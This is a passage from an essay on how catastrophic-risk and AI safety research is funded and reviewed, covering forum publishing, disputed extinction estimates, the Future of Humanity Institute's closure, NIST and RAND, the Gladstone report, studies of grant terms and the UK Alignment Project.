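Much AI safety research never enters a database like OpenAlex. Researchers post it on the AI Alignment Forum, a specialist discussion site, or publish it as a report or preprint (a paper that no journal has yet reviewed). Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues, who collected AI alignment research from many sources and found that only a small fraction had appeared in traditional academic outlets.

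Speed is a good reason to post research online before a journal publishes it. Jehn's team downloaded their data in July 2024 and submitted the paper in December, but it was not published until July 2025, when the figures were a year old. That delay does little harm to a history of the field, but a year-old safety test may concern an AI model that hardly anyone still uses. A forum post can appear the day its author finishes it, and a specialist may find a mistake within hours. Other readers can see the criticism and the author's answer, while many journals keep referees' reports private.

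The drawback is that forum reviewers choose themselves. A journal editor can send a paper on engineered viruses to a virologist who doubts its premise, and can refuse to publish until the author answers. On a forum, that virologist may never see the post. Those who do often share the author's assumptions and know the author personally. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, votes from members whose earlier posts were popular also count for more, so few readers may see an argument that offends established members.

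Research posted on forums also has weak links to older disciplines. Scholars seldom search forums, and Jehn and colleagues consider the work there "essentially lost to everyone outside of these niche communities". A specialist in industrial accidents could study how organisations ignore warnings and never learn that AI researchers are discussing the same problem.

Researchers can have both speed and review. The journal *Earth System Dynamics* put Jehn's manuscript online for public discussion a week after receiving it, and then had two anonymous referees assess it. A newer service, The Unjournal, pays experts to publish evaluations of papers that are already online. The need for speed therefore justifies posting early, but not skipping review. Donors who value speed could pay for the review, for instance by holding back a small part of a grant until outside experts have read the result.

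### Where the probabilities come from

Poor checking matters most for the estimates on which the case for spending depends. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised these in *Exaggerating the risks*, a long series of blog posts. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim that humanity may well face extinction this century needs strong evidence.
2. The best-known probabilities are mostly personal judgements or the results of informal surveys.
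3. Later writers cite these numbers as if the citation were evidence.
4. So a number can appear in many respectable places with very little behind it.

Thorstad gives an example from biosecurity. In 2008 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute passed around a questionnaire at a conference on catastrophic risk. The median answer gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and the report on the survey warned readers to treat the results with caution. In 2017 two researchers connected with the institute used the figure in a peer-reviewed article, as one of three risk estimates, to show that biosecurity was a good use of money. The estimate passed peer review despite its weakness, and publication in a journal made it look more reliable.

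Repetition misleads readers because copied estimates share the same error. Suppose that each of five experts is as likely to overestimate a risk as to underestimate it. The chance that all five overestimate it is about 3 percent if they work independently, but 50 percent if four copy the first.

Defenders of the estimates reply that there are no statistics on human extinction, and that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as though it had one. Toby Ord, whose figures Shulman and Thornley used in their case for public spending, offered them as rough guides to the order of magnitude. This is a fair defence of making an estimate, but it does not excuse later writers who omit Ord's warning that the figures are rough. Even the order of magnitude is in dispute. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, experts and superforecasters exchanged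 arguments for months. Afterwards, the median expert put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 percent.

Others share Thorstad's complaint. Jehn and colleagues describe two earlier reviews of estimation methods, which found that some methods are clearly better than others and that researchers on existential risk often use the flawed ones. In Jehn's summary, a 2023 paper by Thorstad found that the value of prevention depends strongly on the assumptions, but that prevention is probably worth the cost while humanity spends so little on it.

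Better checking can also raise an estimate. Many researchers treat natural catastrophes as a negligible danger because our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 0.15 percent per century, we would have had only about a 5 percent chance of lasting this long, so the true risk was probably lower. In *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, Baum (2022) finds flaws in this argument and concludes that the danger may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. Past survival is weak evidence that a civilisation that depends on power grids and global trade would recover from a huge volcanic eruption. Baum works in the field and published this challenge to a standard belief in a journal that scientists outside the field read.

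### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

The institute behind the 2008 survey had strong academic standing. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 within Oxford's philosophy faculty, and private donors later supplied much of its money. Jehn's team ranked Bostrom, Ord and the astronomer Milan Ćirković as the field's most influential researchers by citations, and Bostrom and Ord both worked at the institute. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

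In a notice on its website, the institute blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. It said the faculty had stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford gave a much less specific account, saying that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It also acknowledged the institute's contribution to a new field.

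In the institute's final report, the researcher Anders Sandberg accepts part of the blame on the institute's behalf. He writes that it put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it misjudged several times how its messages would sound to people elsewhere in the university. It had also kept an informal structure that suited a handful of people but not a larger organisation.

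Neither the Future of Humanity Institute nor Oxford University said that the institute's research was poor, so its closure is weak evidence about the quality of that research. It is better evidence that a donor's money cannot overcome a university's limits on hiring. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of up to about £13 million, much of it conditional on successful hiring. When the faculty froze hiring two years later, the institute could not hire researchers even though a donor was willing to fund them. A public funder would have met the same obstacle, because the university remains the employer whoever provides the grant.

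Other causes are possible. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email from the 1990s, which brought the university bad publicity, but by then the freeze was more than two years old. The faculty may also have had reasons it kept private. Oxford has not given a fuller account, so outsiders know mainly the institute's side.

Its AI governance group had already left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. An independent group can hire whom it likes and pay more than a university, without answering to a faculty board. But it loses colleagues in other subjects who might informally question its work, and its staff have less need to publish in journals because they are not competing for university posts. A donor who moves money from universities to independent groups therefore gets faster work but has to replace some of the checking that universities provide.

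### Congress questions a grant to RAND

In late 2023 members of Congress asked whether such checking was adequate. President Biden had just created an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civil agency known for exact measurement. According to a spokeswoman for the House science committee, NIST told the committee's staff on 2 November that it planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session two weeks later or at a briefing for congressional staff in December.

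On 14 December six members of the committee wrote to NIST's director. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, among the signatories. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they wanted details of how NIST would choose and oversee the research. The members also wrote that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy", give no evidence for their claims and disagree about basic definitions. They asked NIST to hold these groups to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal money.

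The letter did not name the two groups. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cites two unnamed people who said one was RAND, a think tank that has worked for the US armed forces since the 1940s. A footnote to the letter also gave a RAND report as an example of work without academic peer review. That report examined whether AI could help someone plan a biological attack.

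A NIST spokesperson told the reporter that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had not decided anything. The spokesperson would not say whether NIST had told the committee that it planned to work with RAND.

RAND is unusual because it receives money from both donors and security agencies. RAND's *How We Are Funded* lists more than 380 clients and donors. Most of RAND's research is for governments, and its clients include DARPA, the National Security Agency and the NSF. RAND uses donations to study questions that its clients do not ask, and its *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* describes much of that centre's research as initiated by RAND and supported by donors. Donors can therefore give an organisation that works on contract some of the freedom that academics get from a grant.

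Much of this freedom came from a single donor. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend as he saw fit. At least $8.5 million followed on the same terms, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

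Critics saw a conflict of interest because senior RAND staff had helped write the executive order that gave NIST its new AI duties, and RAND now seemed likely to receive money as a result. A letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September described RAND's apparent "outsized role" in the drafting. An open competition with reviewers from outside RAND's circle would have answered much of this criticism.

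The complaint about peer review is harder to judge. RAND does review its work, and its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) guides reviewers from the start of a project to the finished report. But RAND both runs the review and publishes the result, so the process lacks the independence of journal review.

The report in the footnote described a study still in progress. A few weeks after the letter, RAND published the final results and found that the chatbots of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. This would be an odd result to publish if RAND had wanted to please a donor worried about AI and pandemics. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written by someone who had helped to spread earlier warnings and thought it important to publicise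 the negative result too.

The finding was still weak evidence of safety. RAND had recruited 15 small groups to plan an attack, and Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the results as conclusive. Suppose, for illustration, that experts score each plan out of ten, and that scores typically differ by two points from group to group because some groups are more skilled. With eight groups using a chatbot and seven working without one, the chatbot would have to raise the average score by about two points for anyone to distinguish its effect from luck. Peer reviewers could have pointed this out but not fixed it, because that required a larger and more expensive experiment. Today's models are also far more capable than the ones RAND tested.

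Other critics could then cite the letter. Data & Society, a research institute, told NIST in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) that claims about AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. One policy specialist complained to the reporter that people worried about existential risk had no benchmarks. That complaint is out of date, since companies now publish hundreds of tests with their new models, though they run most of them themselves. FedScoop reports that a bill to give NIST's AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law, under its new name, is moving forward in Congress with support from both parties. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, signed the 2023 letter.

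### A report for the State Department

Governments also buy research that no journal reviews. In October 2022 the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned a study of AI risks from Gladstone AI, a small consulting firm, for $250,000. Gladstone published it in March 2024 and recommended legal limits on the computing power companies may use to train a model.

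The firm spent about a year on the work and spoke to more than 200 officials, experts and employees of leading AI companies, according to VentureBeat. One online critic joked that a Twitter poll would have given more representative data. Interviews can indeed misrepresent how common a view is. If 10 percent of AI company employees are very worried, and they are five times as likely as their colleagues to agree to an interview, about 36 percent of the employees interviewed will be very worried, however many take part. But interviews can also uncover facts that don't depend on a representative sample, such as when an engineer shows that a company's models are easy to steal.

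Other criticism was weaker. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that one author had once been interested in a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but that has no bearing on how well he conducted the interviews.

Gladstone's Jeremie Harris said that the department had wanted neutral technical analysis, and that the firm had no outside funding and no ties to anyone with an interest in the outcome. But on the day the report came out, his co-author Mark Beall, who had recently left the firm, launched a political committee to campaign for AI safety. Harris said the committee was entirely independent of Gladstone. There is no evidence that Beall's plans affected the findings, but a journal would normally have asked the authors to declare them.

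Public funding did not bring academic standards to Gladstone's report on a possible catastrophe, though the State Department, which commissioned it, could have asked for them. The Regional Educational Laboratory Program's *Assuring Research Quality* explains that an American education programme once promised outside review of every report it published. The National Academies' study of nuclear war for a weapons agency also went through independent review. Paying ten experts $2,000 each to review Gladstone's draft would have added 8 percent to the price. The department could then have published their comments beside the report, so that members of Congress could see which findings other specialists disputed.

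## What studies of science funding show about research quality

Economists have studied whether the way a funder pays for research changes what groups of scientists or firms produce. Their best evidence comes from fields such as molecular biology and military technology, where they can count citations, patents and sales. To apply this evidence to catastrophic risk, we have to separate the source of the money, such as a foundation or a defence department, from its terms, such as how long a grant lasts and who chooses the topic.

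### Long support for biologists

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put most of his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the method in 2007.

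*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two American funders to examine whether more scientists would take such risks if their funder tolerated early failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change direction whenever they like. It keeps funding scientists for two years after dropping them. The standard NIH grant runs for three to five years and pays for a specific project, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew it.

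The institute appoints outstanding scientists, so comparing them with average ones would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, most of whom went on to depend on NIH grants. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records made them plausible candidates for the institute, then compared how each group's output changed.

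Appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent of papers by 55 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The institute's scientists also moved into newer topics and had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. If the institute had merely picked rising stars, we would expect more successes but not more failures.

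The comparison was not randomized, however, and the institute's judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. The institute also gave its scientists more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH scientists did.

The study, often cited in favour of private funding, compares a private funder offering large, long and flexible support with a public one offering smaller, shorter and stricter support. The prize winners also had private money, typically $60,000 to $80,000 a year for three or four years, but it was too little to run a laboratory, so they still had to satisfy NIH reviewers. A private source alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference.

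### Open calls and specified products

The US Air Force's research programme for small firms allows a cleaner comparison, because the terms of the awards changed while the funder stayed the same. The Air Force traditionally used the programme to request specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Both kinds of call used the same scoring rules and sometimes the same evaluators.

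Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied 2,283 firms that applied to the programme between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from it. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the budget determined how many won. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the award. The table gives the effect of winning, in percentage points.

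| What happened to the firm by early 2023 | Open award | Award for a specified product |
|---|---|---|
| Won a defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 | No gain |
| Raised venture capital | +12 | No gain |
| Obtained a patent | +8.9 | No gain |
| Obtained a highly original patent | +7 | No gain |
| Won further awards from the same kind of programme | No gain | Probably more likely |

The open awards were also smaller: the first stage paid about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a specified call. With $1.5 million, the Air Force could make 30 open awards and expect three or four extra firms to win defence contracts. It could fund only ten awards for specified products with the same money, and would expect no increase in the number of firms winning contracts.

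Open calls attracted younger firms, many from places like Silicon Valley, which might explain their success. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified call before they applied to an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. They also found that the vaguer a specified call was, the more its winners patented. So the terms of a call seem to matter even when the applicants are similar.

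The margins of error are wide, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. The researchers counted any later defence contract, even if it had nothing to do with the technology in the original proposal. The paper discloses that Jason Rathje works for the Air Force and that Sabrina Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the team's own summary, suggests that open calls work best for technologies that civilian companies already develop and that are easy to build in separate parts. Much software for screening DNA orders fits that description better than a model of burning cities does.

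Success in this study also meant being useful to the armed forces or investors. One early winner of an open award was Anduril, a maker of military technology that had won at least $756 million in contracts by 2023. Applicants could choose the technology but had to show that someone in the Air Force might want to buy it. An agency could therefore open up its calls and still steer researchers towards military uses, as Widder and colleagues found in calls for basic research.

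### Defence money and private research

Government spending on defence research could lead companies to spend less of their own money on research. A firm with a government contract may cancel a project it would otherwise have paid for, or the government may hire engineers whom other firms need. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked for this crowding out in data on firms in France and on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

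Governments may give more research money to industries that are already growing, which would make public funding look more effective than it is. To avoid this, Moretti and colleagues used changes in defence research funding to predict how much public research money each industry would get. Defence budgets depend largely on wars and politics, so they should have little to do with an industry's own prospects. They found that a 10 percent rise in government funding for an industry's research led companies in that industry to spend roughly 5 percent more of their own money on research, and productivity also grew faster. But a country that pays for more military research may also order more weapons from the same companies, and those orders could explain part of the increase.

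*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, updated December 2025), a study of the whole US economy, is less encouraging about defence money. It examines large changes in the research funding that Congress has approved since the Second World War for the Pentagon, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation. It tries to exclude changes caused by economic conditions, and tracks productivity for 15 years after each remaining change.

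After an increase in civil research, business productivity rose gradually, and the gain became clear after about eight years. Raising the stock of civil research by 1 percent adds an estimated 0.06 percent to output each year. That stock has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so a 1 percent increase costs 0.039 percent of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives a return of about 150 percent a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent, depending on the method.

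For defence research, they found little evidence of a lasting gain within 15 years, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out, and the benefits may take longer to appear. Private research spending rose after increases in either kind of funding. It rose more after defence increases, but that rise later reversed. This can be consistent with the findings of Moretti and colleagues, who followed particular industries and firms, because in a whole economy one industry may gain engineers that another loses.

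Neither study isolates the effect of military funding itself. In the American study, most of the extra defence money paid for developing and improving products, much of it at companies. Extra civil money paid for relatively more basic research and for lasting increases at universities and government laboratories. Defence work is also more often secret, which keeps other firms from learning from it. A Pentagon grant for basic research with full freedom to publish might have the same effects as a civil grant, but these totals don't show whether it would.

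### Who paid for CRISPR

Scientists turned CRISPR, part of the immune system of some bacteria, into a tool for editing genes. In *Funding CRISPR*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues (2022) examined who paid for each stage of that work. They compared the wording of papers that acknowledged money from four US government agencies and four foundations, then mapped the funders of 228 highly cited papers from the University of California and from a group made up of Harvard, MIT and the Broad Institute.

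Together, the government agencies paid for both research on the bacterial immune system and the development of editing tools. The foundations, except the Howard Hughes institute, mostly paid for the tools. Two military agencies, DARPA and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, funded tool development in the laboratory of the chemist David Liu, alongside the Howard Hughes institute.

In this case the state paid for much of the early science, and many donors joined once it looked useful. Rob Reich's defence of foundations describes the reverse order, in which donors go first and the state follows. Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023) share Reich's optimism. Philanthropy gave US universities and nonprofits $21.5 billion for research in 2021, about 42 percent of what the federal government spent there, and they argue that this variety of donors encourages risk-taking in American science. Conn et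 al. (2025) add that small, quick gifts let scientists try out ideas long before these could win a peer-reviewed competition.

The CRISPR study could easily have missed a single early grant from a small foundation, because Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues left out of their map any organisation that had funded fewer than three of the highly cited papers. Scientists also list their funders without stating what each one paid for, so nobody can tell from these lists what would have happened without a given funder. A few people also account for much of the pattern. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for the method, was an author of almost half of the California papers.

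### How panels judge new ideas

Most large funders, public or private, ask experts to compare proposals. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews studies of how funders treat unconventional work. In one of these, an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. Others found a similar penalty at public agencies in Switzerland and at the European Research Council, which the European Union set up to support risky projects. At the NIH, scientists whose first grant had led to riskier research were 4 to 9.5 percent less likely to have it renewed.

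Private funders can also penalise novel proposals. A 2026 study covered ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panel met, a novel proposal was 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than a conventional one with the same average score. The average success rate was 21.4 percent, so 100 novel proposals would win about 20 grants instead of 21. The penalty therefore seems to arise when people have to agree on a decision. The S-process avoids this step because one enthusiastic recommender is enough for a proposal to be funded.

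Losing one or two grants in a hundred is a small penalty, but it can change what applicants do next. Young researchers whom the European Research Council turned down went on to do less novel work. The study's proposed explanation is that they were preparing a safer application.

A panel that marks down novel proposals may still be right in many cases. Franzoni and Veugelers describe research on chemistry showing that studies of unexplored relationships are more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail. Showing that panels are making a mistake would require knowing what the rejected projects would have achieved, and many of them are never carried out.

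In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether panels' scores predict results. They found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced about 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer papers. The link held between scientists with similar records. The data covered only funded grants, so the study could not show how well panels reject bad proposals.

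The Air Force evaluators did worse on this test. Firms they ranked far above the cutoff were later about as successful as firms that only just won. The two findings are compatible if experts can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't rank those in between. A funder that rejects four out of five applicants would then make many of its closest decisions almost by chance, whether its money is public or private.

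### Sponsors with a product to sell

The clearest evidence that who funds a study can influence its conclusions comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were about a third more likely to have conclusions that favoured the product.

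Poor design, as usually measured, did not explain the difference. Companies could still favour their products in other ways, for example by comparing them with weak rivals or leaving disappointing results unpublished. Part of the difference may not reflect bias, because companies have good reason to pay for large trials only when a product already looks promising.

An AI company that pays for tests of its own models is the nearest equivalent in catastrophic-risk research to a company that funds medical studies of its own products. Foundations and defence departments usually have less at stake in any one result. The nuclear weapons laboratories did have an interest in whether nuclear winter was real, but some of their findings supported it and others did not. The medical evidence is a good reason to check who gains from a result, but it does not reliably show how much bias to expect from a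 funder with nothing to sell.

### What carries over to catastrophic risk

The evidence about terms is more direct than the evidence about sources. The table sets out what each comparison can separate.

| Evidence | What differed | Source or terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Hughes institute and the NIH | Length, freedom, amount and funder | Mostly terms, but the source and the amount changed too |
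| Air Force awards | How tightly the call specified the product | Terms |
| Moretti and colleagues | The amount of public research money, as predicted by defence spending | Source, but with no comparison to civil money |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Defence or civil budgets | Source, mixed with secrecy and the type of work |
| CRISPR papers | Agencies or foundations | Source, but only a description of who paid for what |
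| Panels and novelty | How unusual the proposal was | Neither; the penalty appears with public and private money |
| Company-funded medical studies | Whether the sponsor sold the product | Source |

Even the findings on funding terms depend on some way of telling success from failure. Azoulay and colleagues based their study on the theory that a funder who wants bold research should forgive early failures and reward long-term success. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute did both. It ended about 16 percent of appointments at the first review, where recent results made little difference, and 28 percent at the second, where they mattered much more.

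A funder of catastrophic-risk research can easily give groups years of freedom, but reviewing their work reliably is much harder. Without a reliable review, long grants mostly protect whoever already has one. Suppose a funder supports ten groups for five years, and three of them do valuable work. If its review judges each group correctly nine times out of ten, it can expect to keep 2.7 of the valuable groups and 0.7 of the others. About 80 percent of the next round's money then goes to valuable work. If the review is no better than a coin toss, the figure stays at 30 percent.

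The reliability of the review depends on the subject. Astronomers can count the asteroids a survey has found. A funder can test whether DNA-screening software catches disguised orders for a dangerous virus, or whether a method for detecting hidden goals in AI finds one planted in a model. Long, flexible grants could succeed in this work for the same reasons as in biology. No similar test exists for an estimate of the chance of human extinction or a plan to stop a nuclear war from spreading, so the funder has to rely on expert opinion.

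Citations are a poor measure of research quality. Novel papers take longer to become highly cited and tend to appear in less prestigious journals, according to research that Franzoni and Veugelers describe. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) warns that funders who rely on citations risk favouring fashionable topics over unusual work that could overturn older ideas. The problem is probably worse in a small field with a few large donors, where a paper may be popular because the donors fund its subject.

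Long support may also suit some risks better than others. The Howard Hughes scientists' output exceeded the comparison group's only four or five years after their appointment. That is a reasonable wait for research on feeding people after a nuclear war. In AI, a scientist who began a five-year appointment in 2021 would have started before ChatGPT existed and finished with models that hardly anyone had expected. Long funding would have been of little use to that scientist without the freedom to change projects. Azoulay and colleagues could not separate the effects of long funding and this freedom, because the institute offered both. In research on dangerous viruses, someone other than the scientist should review each change of direction.

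The findings on productivity are the least applicable to research on catastrophic risk. A vaccine platform that prevents a pandemic keeps output from collapsing, but in a decade without a pandemic it adds almost nothing to measured productivity. Defence research could therefore be excellent at preventing catastrophes and still show no return in the data that Fieldhouse and Mertens used. Their point about secrecy is more relevant, because protective research is most valuable when other laboratories, companies and countries can use it.

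Donors could test the effect of grant length in their own field instead of relying on evidence from others. A large foundation with 100 applicants of similar quality could choose half by lot to receive three-year grants and give the rest one-year grants with the same yearly budget. Four years later, outside experts could grade the work without knowing which grant each person had received. The grades would still be opinions, but the comparison would separate the effect of grant length from the talent of the recipients.

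## Arrangements that mix public and private money

A fund that takes money from both governments and private donors could continue if one contributor left, and could prevent any single contributor from controlling its research. Whether it does depends on who chooses the projects, who may publish the results and who can withdraw funding.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026, new contributors had raised the total to more than £27 million (about $36 million). That is only about 2 percent of what private funders expect to give for AI safety this year, but the fund has sixteen contributors of very different kinds.

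*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the AI Security Institute, lists most of the contributors. The public contributors include the institute, two other British research funders, and bodies from Canada and Australia. The companies are OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The rest are foundations, donor funds and venture investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

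The three British public funders among the sixteen named contributors all get their budgets from the same department, so the sixteen are not all independent sources. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21 percent of the total. The press release does not give the other contributors' amounts, so outsiders cannot calculate how concentrated the funding is. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs research funds for donors, contributes and also helps administer OpenAI's grant.

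The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's researchers, called research sponsors, judged short first proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. They chose 101 to continue and helped those applicants improve their plans over several weeks. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. Sixty projects in eight countries won grants, about one in 13 applications.

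The panel's independence protects applicants less than it seems to, because about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came in the first stage, which the institute's staff judged. A proposal that did not fit the institute's view of alignment would probably have been rejected before any independent reviewer saw it.

The winners work in fields including economics, mathematics and cognitive science. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives would keep an AI system under control, including what it should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method with more predictable results. A civil science agency might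 also support this kind of open-ended research.

### OpenAI's money and the choice of projects

OpenAI has a stake in research that could make its products look safe or unsafe. It states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases how many already vetted projects can be funded.

The timing supports this, because applicants submitted their full proposals in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its contribution. Suppose a panel has ranked 100 proposals that cost £450,000 each, the average size of the project's grants. It can fund the first 33 with £15 million, or the first 60 with £27 million. A company that adds £5.6 million after the ranking pays for about 12 more projects without choosing them.

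But the rules would have allowed a contributor to do more. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says each funder "may review and score application according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. OpenAI's statement suggests that it did not use this right, but a future contributor could use it to pay only for proposals it liked. The institute could prevent this by requiring contributors to accept the panel's ranking.

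OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do alignment research that requires the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that independent researchers should explore theories and unusual ideas. This division of labour is sensible for finding new methods, but it is less suitable for finding out whether a company's models are safe, because outsiders need access to those models to check the company's results.

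Some of the project's advisers have ties to its grantees or funders. The advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers guide the fund's direction, while the panel and the selection board judge individual proposals. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, but its announcement of LawZero's grant does not mention that Bengio is on the advisory board. Publishing who withdrew from which decisions would let readers judge how well the institute handled conflicts of interest.

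### Terms of the grants

Researchers asked the AI Security Institute whether their publications would need approval. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute's reply, says any limits would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. Ordinary grant rules would usually apply, but projects backed by venture capital might have to protect commercial information. DARPA's general policy is clearer because it rules out publication restrictions on fundamental research. An academic could therefore prefer the military agency's publication terms to those of a civil fund that includes company money.

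The researchers own what they invent, but the project gets a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This could help a safety method spread quickly, including to the AI companies that contribute.

The institute pays its grants much as a customer pays a contractor. Researchers report on their milestones and receive the money monthly in arrears. On a one-year grant of £450,000, a team would have to spend £37,500 each month before the institute reimbursed it. A university can easily do that, but a new nonprofit may need reserves or an advance payment, which the institute makes only in exceptional cases. If the team cannot finish, the funders can end the grant or ask for some of the money back.

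The intended length of projects also depended on the source of the money. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Even two years is much shorter than the five-year appointments that seem to have encouraged bolder work in biology.

Grants of at most £1 million or so may also be too small for some important work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The specialists judged whether solving each area's main problems would greatly reduce severe harm, and whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Eight areas scored high for importance but low for what $10 million could achieve, even though that sum is more than a quarter of the Alignment Project's total funding. These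 areas include protecting the hardware and software that AI depends on, and finding out what a model knows but does not reveal.

The survey is only a rough guide, because 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part and some areas got only three or four ratings. But if the respondents are right, a fund that spreads its money over 60 projects needs a larger programme alongside it.

### The second round

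In February, both the department and the institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, the programme had closed applications, and its website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The website gives no reason for the change. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

All sixteen contributors depended on one institute to organise a second round, so having many contributors did not guarantee one. A mixed fund can survive the loss of a contributor but still stop if its organiser runs short of staff or changes its plans.

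The institute had also lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving praised the institute and said he was leaving for family reasons, to start a nonprofit for alignment research in California. The nonprofit, Resolution, soon raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months. That is more than four times what the Alignment Project's sixteen contributors had put together for 60 projects. Resolution can now plan and hire on a scale that no Alignment Project grant would allow, but it depends heavily on a single funder.

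### From safety to security

The institute is part of a civil department, so its grants are not defence money. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note on Irving's *Why I joined AISI*. The change of name raised the question of whether ministers wanted a different kind of research.

Three weeks after the UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, it opened a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put the fund's total at £5 million and described its subjects as critical to national security. The institute's *Grants* page also lists 20 projects from an earlier programme on the risks that AI poses to systems such as hospitals and power grids, and these continued under the new name.

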